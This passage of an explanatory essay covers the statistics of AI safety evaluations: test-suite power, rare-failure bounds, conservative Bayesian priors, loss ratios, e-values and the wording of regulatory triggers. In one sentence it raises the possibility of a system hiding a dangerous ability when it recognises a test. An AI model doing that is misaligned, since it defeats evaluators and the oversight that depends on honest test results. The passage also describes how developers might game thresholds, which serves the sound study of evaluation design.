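The official wants the right-hand column, and she can't fill it in from the number of prompts.

### Eight test suites

Kaur applied these calculations to eight published test suites. The results for four of them show the range.

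| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5% | Probability of a clean result at a rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 78% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12% |

None of the eight suites had 80% power to detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, which would take about 3,700 prompts for each of the two systems. This matters to a developer who claims that a new system is safer than the last one. Putting an upper limit on a single system's rate is much easier. If no trial fails, seven of the eight suites are large enough to show that the rate is below 1%, but none is large enough to show that it is below 0.1%.

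The audit uses only the number of prompts in each suite and harm rates that Kaur assumed, so its percentages describe what tests of these sizes could detect and don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites in the table don't measure harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe requests that a system might wrongly refuse, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes them because developers use all eight suites to support the same kind of claim.

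In a preliminary review of nine documents that developers had published about leading systems, Kaur found only one result that gave both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of trials. Without those two numbers, a reader can't apply even the rule of three.

### Better searching instead of more prompts

The likelihood ratio formula works not only for a fixed list of prompts but also for a team of experts who spend a week trying to draw out a harmful answer, provided the whole campaign counts as one trial. The official then needs to know how often such a team would succeed against an unsafe system and how often it would succeed against a safe one.

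Suppose a team would succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio of unsafe to safe is 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth. Kaur calculates that a fixed list would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide as much evidence at a harm rate of 0.1%. But if the team would also succeed against 85% of safe systems, the ratio is only two thirds. A high success rate against unsafe systems is therefore not enough to make a failure strong evidence of safety, and developers who publish "attack success rates" do not report the rate against safe systems.

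These percentages are illustrations. To measure the rate for unsafe systems, testers need a positive control, a system known to have the dangerous ability. According to Kaur, laboratories often build such systems but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them. The rate for safe systems is harder to measure because someone first has to know that a system is safe. A system that hides an ability when it recognises a test would also make the team look more reliable than it is.

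*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that current tests are generally not enough to rule out a given harmful capability. It also notes that the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower limit on the worst the system could do.

### Showing that a capability is absent

The one-sided test from Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also applies to rare harms. For a threshold of 1%, its simplest version requires 299 trials with no harmful result. A system with a true rate of exactly 1% would wrongly pass 5% of the time. A safer system, with a true rate of 0.1%, would still fail 26% of the time. To clear the safer system more reliably, a tester can run 628 trials and allow up to two harmful results. The safer system would then fail only about 3% of the time.

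Their sequential test can save some of those trials. It builds on the sequential probability ratio test, in which the tester updates a likelihood ratio after every trial. When the test compares rates of 1% and 0.1%, each clean trial lowers the ratio by about 0.9% and each harmful result multiplies it by ten. The tester might stop and declare the capability absent when the ratio falls to one twentieth, or stop without clearing the system when it rises to 20. These limits keep both kinds of error at or below 5%. With no harmful results, the test ends after 332 trials. A system with a true rate of 0.1% needs about 420 trials on average, a third fewer than the 628, which is consistent with their reported saving of up to 40%.

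With five capabilities, the Bonferroni correction raises the number of clean trials each one needs to show a rate below 1% from 299 to 459. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer Simes's less strict correction, which compares the smallest of the five p-values with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. In its basic form, though, it can reject only the hypothesis that the system has all five capabilities, which is much weaker than showing that it has none.

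Whether a developer needs to correct for running several tests depends on the claim. A developer who publishes five separate findings that a capability is absent needs the correction to limit the chance that any of them is wrong. No correction is needed if the developer releases a system only when it passes all five tests, because a system with one of the capabilities would pass the test for that capability at most 5% of the time.

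When a study looks for harm, correcting for multiple comparisons makes a real harm harder to establish. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), a framework for trials of whether AI helps people cause harm, warns that Bonferroni corrections can hide real risks and asks researchers to report uncorrected p-values as well. It also asks researchers who find "no significant difference" to run an equivalence test, which checks whether the effect lies within limits they set in advance.

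Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's abstract doesn't name the published evaluations they found too small, so an official can't use it to decide which results to distrust. But she can check a result herself if she knows the threshold and the number of trials. Fifty trials with no failures give an upper bound of 5.8% on the failure rate, so they can't show that the rate is below a threshold of 1%.

### A billion hours without a failure

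Engineers met this problem decades ago with software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. The best-known requirement for civil airliners allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours of flight. Even at that limit, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years has about a 10% probability of at least one such failure.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked what a long test without failures shows about software that must almost never fail. They found that an observer who starts from a particular kind of ignorance and sees the software run for some period without failing should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To give it a 50% chance of running for a billion hours without failing, the observer would first have to see it do so for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

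The same result holds almost exactly for separate trials. With a flat prior, the probability that the next m trials are all clean after n clean ones is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + m + 1).

After 520 clean trials, the chance that the next trial is clean is 99.8%. The chance that the next 520 are all clean is 521 ÷ 1,041, or 50.05%, and the chance that the next million are all clean is 0.05%. This calculation therefore doesn't support reading "no harmful answers in 520 trials" as meaning that harm won't occur in use.

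A different prior can greatly change the answer. Suppose the official gives 50% credence to the system never causing this harm and spreads the rest evenly over all rates. After 520 clean trials, she should be 99.8% sure that the rate is exactly zero and 99.9% sure that the next 520 trials will be clean. Such a prior can make sense for a short program that engineers have proved correct. It is much harder to defend for a language model, because the model chooses its words partly at random and nobody can check it line by line.

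Littlewood and Strigini showed how much a strong conclusion depends on the prior. In one example, an observer wants to conclude that a program has a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, but has tested it for only 1,000. One prior that supports this conclusion already put the chance at 45.8% before the test, so 1,000 hours without failure added about four percentage points.

They also found other sources of confidence weak. A good record helps only a little. Starting from a flat prior, an official who knows that all ten of a developer's earlier systems met a requirement should give the eleventh a probability of 11 ÷ 12, or 92%, of meeting it, and this assumes the new system is like the old ones. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures can show that it didn't. A developer who retrains a system after a harmful answer should likewise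 restart the count of clean trials.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back on their argument. They thought it still held, but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. Faster computers had made much longer tests possible, and the main doubt had become whether a test would detect a failure. An AI test has the same weakness. If the grader detects only 80% of harmful answers, 520 clean trials give an upper bound of 0.72% instead of 0.57%.

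### The worst prior consistent with a few beliefs

An expert who believes that a harm is rare may be unable to specify a full prior distribution for its rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, require only one statement from the expert, such as being 90% sure that the rate is below some value. Conservative Bayesian inference then finds the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic result.

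Suppose that, before any tests, an expert is 99% sure that a program fails less than once in 100,000 demands. The expert has said nothing about the remaining 1% of probability, so the worst prior assigns all of it to the program always failing. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1%. Bishop and colleagues had heard engineers argue that such an expert could safely treat a failure rate of one in 1,000 as certain, but on the worst prior that is too optimistic by a factor of ten.

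Trials without failures help a great deal, because a system that always fails can't pass them. After 520 such trials, the worst failure rate for the unexplained cases is about 0.2%, which is low enough for a system to pass the test but high enough to cause trouble later. As Strigini (2023) put it in a talk, "even if this system belongs to the unlucky 10%, it cannot be very bad".

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) applies the method to robots and gives 90% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 as an example of a suitable belief. The table shows the highest probability of harm on the next trial that is consistent with that belief, and the same for a much stronger belief. Both are calculated with the formula for clean trials in Salako and Muhammad (2025), *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference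 Problems*.

| Clean trials | 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 | 90% sure the rate is at most 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 10 |
| 520 | 1 in 930 | 1 in 13,000 |
| 5,200 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 117,000 |
| 52,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 570,000 |

With the weaker belief, the first 520 clean trials provide nearly all the improvement in the worst case, and the next 50,000 add almost nothing. The expert never said that the rate might be lower than one in 1,000, so the worst prior gives lower rates no probability. With the stronger belief, more testing keeps lowering the worst case, but after 520 trials it is still about 76 times the rate that the expert was 90% sure of.

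Each result is a limit that applies to everyone who accepts the expert's statement and the statistical model, not a credence that anyone holds. Salako and Muhammad point out that the worst prior puts all its weight on a few exact rates, which no expert believes. The worst prior also changes with the claim, so one that is cautious about the next trial may not be cautious about the rate itself. The official can use the limit without settling the rest of the prior, but she still has to ask why the expert is 90% sure. The limit also depends on the trials being independent, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the result significantly.

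In the early 1990s, the software-based protection system at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the experts couldn't agree that the evidence supported this. A review of the whole plant found that one in 1,000 would be enough, partly because the reactor also had a simpler hardware protection system, for which a stronger reliability claim could be justified. The regulators licensed the plant on that basis, and later testing of the software supported the one in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

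## How to choose a trigger from the costs of error

Like the regulators at Sizewell B, an official deciding about Claude Sonnet 4 may be able to act without settling the disputed number. Depending on her prior, she is 50% or 87% sure that the model's true rate on the deduplication task is above 20%. If missing a dangerous system would be far worse than restricting a safe one, she would restrict the model at either probability.

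### The break-even probability

Suppose, for the sake of the example, that a true rate above 20% makes a system dangerous. The official can make two mistakes. Let restricting a safe system cost 1 and releasing a dangerous one cost L, the loss ratio. If p is her probability that the system is dangerous, releasing it has an expected cost of p × L and restricting it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Restricting is cheaper when p × L is greater than 1 − p, which means when

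p > 1 ÷ (1 + L).

At L = 100 the line is 1 ÷ 101, or just under 1%. Credences of 50% and 87% are far above it, and so is the 3% she would get from the prior most favourable to the developer. At L = 1 the line is 50%, so she should impose a restriction if her credence is 87% and is indifferent if it is 50%.

Nobody can measure L exactly, but the official can calculate how large it would have to be to justify a restriction, which is (1 − p) ÷ p. This threshold is 0.15 at a credence of 87%, 1 at 50% and 32 at 3%. A developer who accepts the 3% and still opposes the restriction has to argue that releasing a dangerous system is less than 32 times as bad as restricting a safe one, which people can debate without more statistics.

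### How much evidence a clean test must supply

Kaur uses the same rule to work out how large a test must be if it finds no harm. Let O₀ be the prior odds that the system is unsafe. A clean result multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, and the official should release the system only if the resulting odds are no higher than 1 ÷ L. The likelihood ratio therefore has to be no higher than

τ = 1 ÷ (L × O₀).

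With L = 100 and even prior odds, τ is 0.01, so an unsafe system must be 100 times less likely than a safe one to produce only clean trials. The table shows roughly how many clean trials that takes when the safe system has half the harm rate of the unsafe one. The first column of results is Kaur's, and the other two apply the same formula to a higher loss ratio and a lower prior.

| Unsafe harm rate | L = 100, even odds | L = 1,000, even odds | L = 100, 10% of systems unsafe |
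|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 914 | 1,371 | 478 |
| 0.1% | 9,203 | 13,805 | 4,812 |
| 0.01% | 92,096 | 138,145 | 48,155 |

If the mistake is ten times as bad, the test needs only 50% more trials, but if the harm is ten times rarer, it needs ten times as many. So two officials can roughly agree on the number of trials even if one thinks L is 100 and the other thinks it is 1,000, but they can't if they disagree about the prior. If only 1% of systems are unsafe, τ is 0.99 and two clean trials are enough at a harm rate of 1%, because the official was almost willing to release the system without a test.

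These figures also depend on treating the two harm rates as sharply different. The calculation assigns a loss of L to releasing the unsafe system and no loss to releasing the safe one, although the safe one causes half as much harm. A loss ratio of 100 is hard to defend for a system that does only twice the damage of an acceptable one, unless the consequences change abruptly at the threshold between them. An official who doesn't believe they do has to assign a loss to each possible harm rate.

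### Wald's approach

Starting in 1939, the statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory on this idea. He judged a rule by its expected loss at each possible value of the unknown quantity. The table lists these losses for three possible rules for a 29-trial deduplication test, with L = 100.

| Rule | Expected loss if the true rate is 10% | Expected loss if the true rate is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Clear a system with at most 1 success | 0.80 | 0.04 |
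| Clear a system with at most 5 successes | 0.06 | 9.3 |
| Never clear a system | 1 | 0 |

No rule in the table is best at both rates. An official with a prior can take the Bayesian approach and choose the rule with the lowest average loss, weighting each true rate by how probable she thinks it is. If the people involved can't agree on a prior, they can use the minimax criterion and choose the rule whose worst expected loss is smallest.

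For this test, the worst cases are at the threshold, because a system with a rate just over 20% behaves almost exactly like one just under it. Let α be the probability that the rule clears such a system. If the system is just over the line, the expected loss is α × L, and if it is just under, the expected loss is 1 − α. Raising α makes one of these larger and the other smaller, so the worst case is mildest when they are equal, at

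α = 1 ÷ (1 + L).

This is a significance test of the hypothesis that the system is dangerous. Its level equals the Bayesian break-even probability, but here it describes how often a borderline system would pass in repeated tests, and nobody has to adopt it as a degree of belief. With L = 100, the level is 0.99%, and a system passes only if it has no successes in 29 trials.

### What a 5% level implies

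The formula can also be used in reverse, to find the L that a significance level implies. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, notes that a 5% test is minimax if one kind of error is 19 times as bad as the other, and a 1% test if it is 99 times as bad. Which error is treated as worse depends on the starting hypothesis. A tester who presumes that the system is dangerous, and clears it only if the data reject that hypothesis at the 5% level, acts as if L were 19. If she presumes instead that it is safe, and restricts it only if the data reject safety at the 5% level, she acts as if L were 1/19. She is then treating a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as releasing a dangerous system, which few people would accept in a rule about biological weapons.

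Most people who use 5% have never thought about a ratio of 19, so it may not reflect how they actually weigh the two errors. Tetenov also objects that this way of counting losses treats a tiny error and a huge one alike. If the loss instead grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, and the two kinds of error have equal weight, the minimax rule is to do whatever the data favour, by however small a margin. This is a test at the 50% level. With bell-curve measurements, a 5% level then requires one error to weigh 102 times as much as the other, and a 1% level requires 970 times. A weight of 3 gives a level of about 34%. Anyone who uses losses to justify a 5% level should therefore say how the loss grows as well as how large it is.

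Minimax also gives an absurd answer if the official ignores what people lose when she restricts a safe system. Tetenov (2017) points out in *Statistical decision theory with economic incentives* that minimax then never approves anything new, because any test might let something harmful through, while the status quo is treated as causing no loss.

### One decision or a thousand

A natural way to reconcile frequentists and Bayesians would be to use their approaches for different decisions. A regulator who applies one rule to many systems has reason to control how often the rule errs, as Neyman wanted. A person deciding about one system needs a credence that this system is dangerous.

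In the earlier example, 5% of 1,000 systems are dangerous, and the test misses 10 of the dangerous ones and flags 47.5 of the safe ones. With L = 100, the misses add up to a loss of 1,000 and the false alarms to 47.5, for a total of 1,047.5. Restricting all 1,000 systems without testing them would bring a loss of only 950, one for each safe system, so the regulator would do better not to use the test.

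An official judging a single system from the same group reaches the same verdict as the regulator. Even if the system passes, its probability of being dangerous is 1.1%, slightly above the 0.99% threshold, so she should restrict it whatever the result. The two agree because the official's prior probability that this system is dangerous is the share of dangerous systems that the regulator used.

The regulator could keep the test and change its cut-off. If the test's scores follow a bell curve, her costs are lowest when it flags 28% of the safe systems. It then misses one or two of the 50 dangerous ones, and the total cost falls to about 408. If 1% of the systems were dangerous instead of 5%, the best false-alarm rate would be 11%. She can control her error rates without knowing what share of the systems is dangerous, but she needs to know that share to choose the best rates. Wald proved a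 similar, more general result. Under fairly broad conditions, any rule that can't be improved at one true rate without doing worse at another is the Bayesian rule for some prior, or a limit of such rules.

So the division moves the dispute without settling it. Both decision-makers need to know how common dangerous systems are and whether the one in front of them belongs to that population, which is the reference class problem again. It makes more sense for the regulator than for the official to adopt a minimax rule, which doesn't require guessing the mix of safe and dangerous systems, and to publish an error rate that holds for any mix. Developers can check that rate and know that she treats them all alike, whereas a credence may change when a different official takes over the file. The drawback is that a minimax rule may lead to much larger losses from errors than the best rule for the systems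 that actually arrive.

### Tests that deter

The mix also depends on the rule, because developers decide what to submit. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, imagine a drug company that can pay $10 million for a trial. The trial leads to approval for 5% of ineffective drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval is worth $100 million, a company that knows its drug is ineffective would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run one, and every approved drug works. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average. With 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56% of approved drugs would then be ineffective.

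The trial and its error rates are the same in both cases, but a 5% level is strict in one and weak in the other. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) makes the same point about the US drug regulator, whose false positives increase when high profits lead companies to submit drugs of doubtful value.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derives the significance level that deters companies from seeking approval for products they know are bad. Such a company gains nothing on average from a trial if the probability of wrongful approval is below the cost of the trial divided by the profit from approval. For an average late-stage drug trial, he puts the cost at $119 million and the profit at $802 million, which gives a level of 14.9%. For a drug in the top tenth by sales, the level is 2.7%. On this view, a regulator chooses the level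 to deter these companies rather than to learn whether a product works.

This explains why significance testing sets an absolute limit on one kind of error before taking the other into account. If the supply of bad proposals is almost endless, a rule that makes them even slightly profitable will attract an overwhelming number of them. In Tetenov's analysis, a Bayesian regulator with a prior about the proposals would be somewhat more lenient, accepting a few slightly harmful products in order to approve more good ones. As the share of bad proposals in her prior approaches 100%, her rule approaches the deterrent test. She would also have trouble forming that prior, because she can't observe the products that the existing rule deters.

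Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, go further and get a posterior probability out of the developer's behaviour. Let C be the cost of the trial, R the reward for approval and α the significance level. A developer that looks after its own interests pays for a trial only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least C ÷ R. The chance that the product is bad and gets approved anyway is at most α. Dividing one by the other gives

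P(bad, given approval) ≤ α × R ÷ C.

The probability on the left is the developer's own, and the regulator can limit it without having a prior or knowing the developer's. Another version of the result needs no priors. In any group of developers, either the expected share of bad products among those approved stays below the limit, or the developers lose money overall. This result best connects the two camps, because the error rate limits the probability that an approved product is bad.

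The link between significance levels and probabilities is weak for AI systems because tests cost little compared with the profits from release. If an evaluation costs $100,000 and release is worth $1 billion, C ÷ R is one in 10,000. At a 5% level, the upper limit on the probability is then 500, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1. To keep bluffers out, the regulator would need a level below 0.01%, and in a 46-trial deduplication test only a system with no successes would meet it. She could instead raise the cost of trying by requiring a deposit that the developer forfeits on failure. With a $50 million deposit, C ÷ R is about 5%, and a 1% level limits the probability to about 20%.

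Even a large deposit deters only developers who suspect that their system is dangerous. A developer that wrongly believes its system is safe will apply anyway. The bound from Bates and colleagues still holds under that developer's beliefs, but those beliefs are mistaken. Drug companies usually have years of earlier trials to learn from, and AI developers probably don't know as much about what their systems can do.

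Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (Hossain, Chen and Chen, 2025), the regulator anticipates which companies will apply and picks a p-value threshold that balances wrongful approvals against wrongful refusals. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change course as results come in.

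### Levels chosen after the result

A tester must choose a significance level before seeing the data, but the stakes often become clear only afterwards. Suppose a developer tests a system for release to a few researchers, gets an unusually good result, and asks to release it to paying customers or to publish its weights. If the system is dangerous, these three releases would cause losses of 20, 100 and 500. The official who approves releases wants the expected loss from a dangerous system to be at most 1. It seems reasonable to allow the widest release for which the p-value times the loss is at most 1, which means a p-value of at most 0.05 for researchers, 0.01 for customers and 0.002 for publication.

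Grünwald (2022), in *Beyond Neyman-Pearson*, shows with these numbers, in an example about vaccination campaigns of three sizes, that the rule breaks its own limit. For a borderline dangerous system every p-value is equally likely, so the expected loss is

4% × 20 + 0.8% × 100 + 0.2% × 500 = 2.6.

If strong results also prompt people to propose more drastic actions, the expected loss in his example is 3, and with more options it can grow without limit.

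His remedy is the e-value, a statistic that is never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It is easiest to understand as the money the official ends up with after betting $1 against the hypothesis at odds that are fair or worse for her. If the hypothesis is that a system's harm rate is 1% or more, she could multiply her money by 0.995 ÷ 0.99, or about 1.005, after every clean trial and halve it after every harmful one. After Kaur's 914 clean trials she would have about $100, and she would have to be very lucky to get that much if the hypothesis were true.

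With e-values, the official can allow the widest release whose loss is no more than the e-value times her limit. In the example, an e-value of 100 permits release to customers but not publication. If the system is dangerous, the e-value averages at most 1, so the rule keeps the average loss within her limit. This holds no matter who proposed the releases or when. She can also stop testing whenever she likes, or commission a second test in response to the first and multiply the two e-values.

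This flexibility makes the test less sensitive. An e-value has to reach 20 to reject a hypothesis at the 5% level. Against the hypothesis that Claude Opus 4's true rate is 20% or lower, its 15 successes in 46 trials give an e-value of only 7.1 if the tester bets on a rate of 35%, although the p-value of 0.030 was low enough to reject. In one of Grünwald's examples, intervals based on e-values are about 1.4 times as wide as ordinary ones, and for many common statistical problems nobody has yet developed a good e-value. The official still has to set her limit in advance, and Grünwald suggests basing it on the loss from doing nothing when she should have acted.

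Neither an e-value of 100 nor a p-value of 0.01 means that the system has a 1% probability of being dangerous. But Grünwald also warns Bayesians who rely on general-purpose priors. He constructs a case in which the posterior from such a prior puts the expected loss at no more than 1, while the actual average loss over many decisions grows without limit because the stakes depend on the data. The example is extreme, but it means that a regulator who uses flat-prior credences for every case has no guarantee about her long-run losses.

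E-values also fit the theory of deterrence. Bates and colleagues (2022) prove that a company can't profit on average by bluffing if its earnings are capped at its trial's cost multiplied by the trial's e-value. After a $10 million trial with an e-value of 7, the company could earn up to $70 million. An AI regulator could similarly cap a system's revenue or number of users, and raise the cap as evidence accumulates.

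### Four ways to write the trigger

A rule can refer to the test score, a limit on the true rate, a probability, or expected costs. The table shows a clause of each kind for the deduplication test and what each party would have to supply.

| Trigger | Example clause | From the regulator | From the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimate | Safeguards apply if the system succeeds in more than 20% of trials. | The threshold and the number of trials | The count of successes |
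| Confidence bound | Safeguards apply unless the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is below 20%. | The threshold, the confidence level and a definition of an independent trial | The counts and the plan for stopping |
| Posterior probability | Safeguards apply if the probability that the true rate exceeds 20% is above 1%, using the regulator's prior. | The threshold, the probability and the prior | The counts, including those for earlier systems |
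| Expected loss | Safeguards apply if release has a higher expected cost than restriction under the published schedule. | The prior and the cost at each true rate | The counts and evidence about the benefits of release |

If the regulator uses a flat prior and L = 100, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 both trigger all four clauses. The clauses give different results for weaker systems. A system with five successes in 29 trials would trigger all but the point-estimate clause. A system with one success in 29 would not trigger the confidence clause either, but its probability of being over the threshold would be 1.05%, just enough to trigger the other two.

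A developer can game the point-estimate clause by running a short test, so the clause has to fix the number of trials. A system with a true rate of 25% fails to trigger the clause about 23% of the time with 29 trials and 63% of the time with five. The developer can also put little effort into bringing out the system's abilities. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models dangerous-capability tests as giving a lower limit on how dangerous a system is, so poor testing biases the estimate downwards and delays the discovery that a system has crossed a threshold. Weak effort undermines the other clauses too, since they all use the same counts.

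The confidence clause removes the advantage of a short test only because the developer has to show that the rate is low. If safeguards applied only when the lower limit was above 20%, a system with a true rate of 50% would avoid them in a five-trial test 81% of the time. Under the clause as written, a developer can still overstate the sample size by counting related prompts, or an expert's successive probes, as independent trials. It can also repeat the test. Fourteen trials with no successes are enough to pass, which happens 4.4% of the time when the true rate is exactly 20%. If the developer runs the test five times in private and reports the best run, its chance of passing rises to 20%. Michaillat and McCloskey, in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, start from the same problem in research, where scientists have a reason to hunt for significant results because those results bring greater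 rewards.

Whether the regulator should demand a stricter level for repeated tests depends partly on what the tests cost. Viviano, Wüthrich and Niehaus, in *A model of multiple hypothesis testing*, find that such a correction is appropriate to the extent that research costs don't depend on the number of hypotheses tested, and unnecessary if costs rise in proportion to that number. Once a developer has built an automated evaluation, another run costs little, which is a reason to apply the correction.

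The posterior clause shifts the dispute to the choice of prior. A developer will argue that its system resembles earlier ones that scored badly, so the clause specifies the regulator's own prior. The regulator also needs the results of private runs, because no prior can correct for counts she never sees.

The expected-loss clause is the only one of the four that distinguishes degrees of danger. Suppose one system has a 10% chance of a true rate of 21% and another has a 10% chance of a true rate of 90%. The posterior clause treats them alike, although a sensible loss schedule would count the second as worse. But the developer knows most about the benefits of release and has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. If it persuades the regulator that L is 20 instead of 100, the threshold rises from 1% to 4.8%, and a system with a 3% probability of being dangerous no longer sets off the trigger.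 Legislators may also dislike publishing a figure for how bad a catastrophe would be, although any trigger they adopt implies one.

Providers can also exploit a rule that combines several thresholds. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that use incentives to keep out providers who break a requirement and retain those who comply. It proves that a rule can do both only if every random mixture of non-compliant systems is also non-compliant. Rules with several thresholds usually fail this condition. Suppose a service must refuse more than 90% of dangerous biology requests and more than 90% of dangerous hacking requests. One system refuses 100% of the biology requests and 82% of the hacking requests, and another refuses 82% and 100%. Neither complies, but a provider that sends each request to one of the two with equal probability refuses 91% of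 each kind. The regulator could ban all such mixtures, but that would also exclude a single system that refuses 91% of each kind.

Outsiders can judge a regulator's trigger, however it is worded, only if they know why its threshold was chosen. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers claim an outside team found no weapons uplift above a threshold, they almost never publish the reason for that threshold. Readers can't tell whether the developer chose it for a loss ratio of 100, for a ratio of 1/19, or without considering the costs of error.
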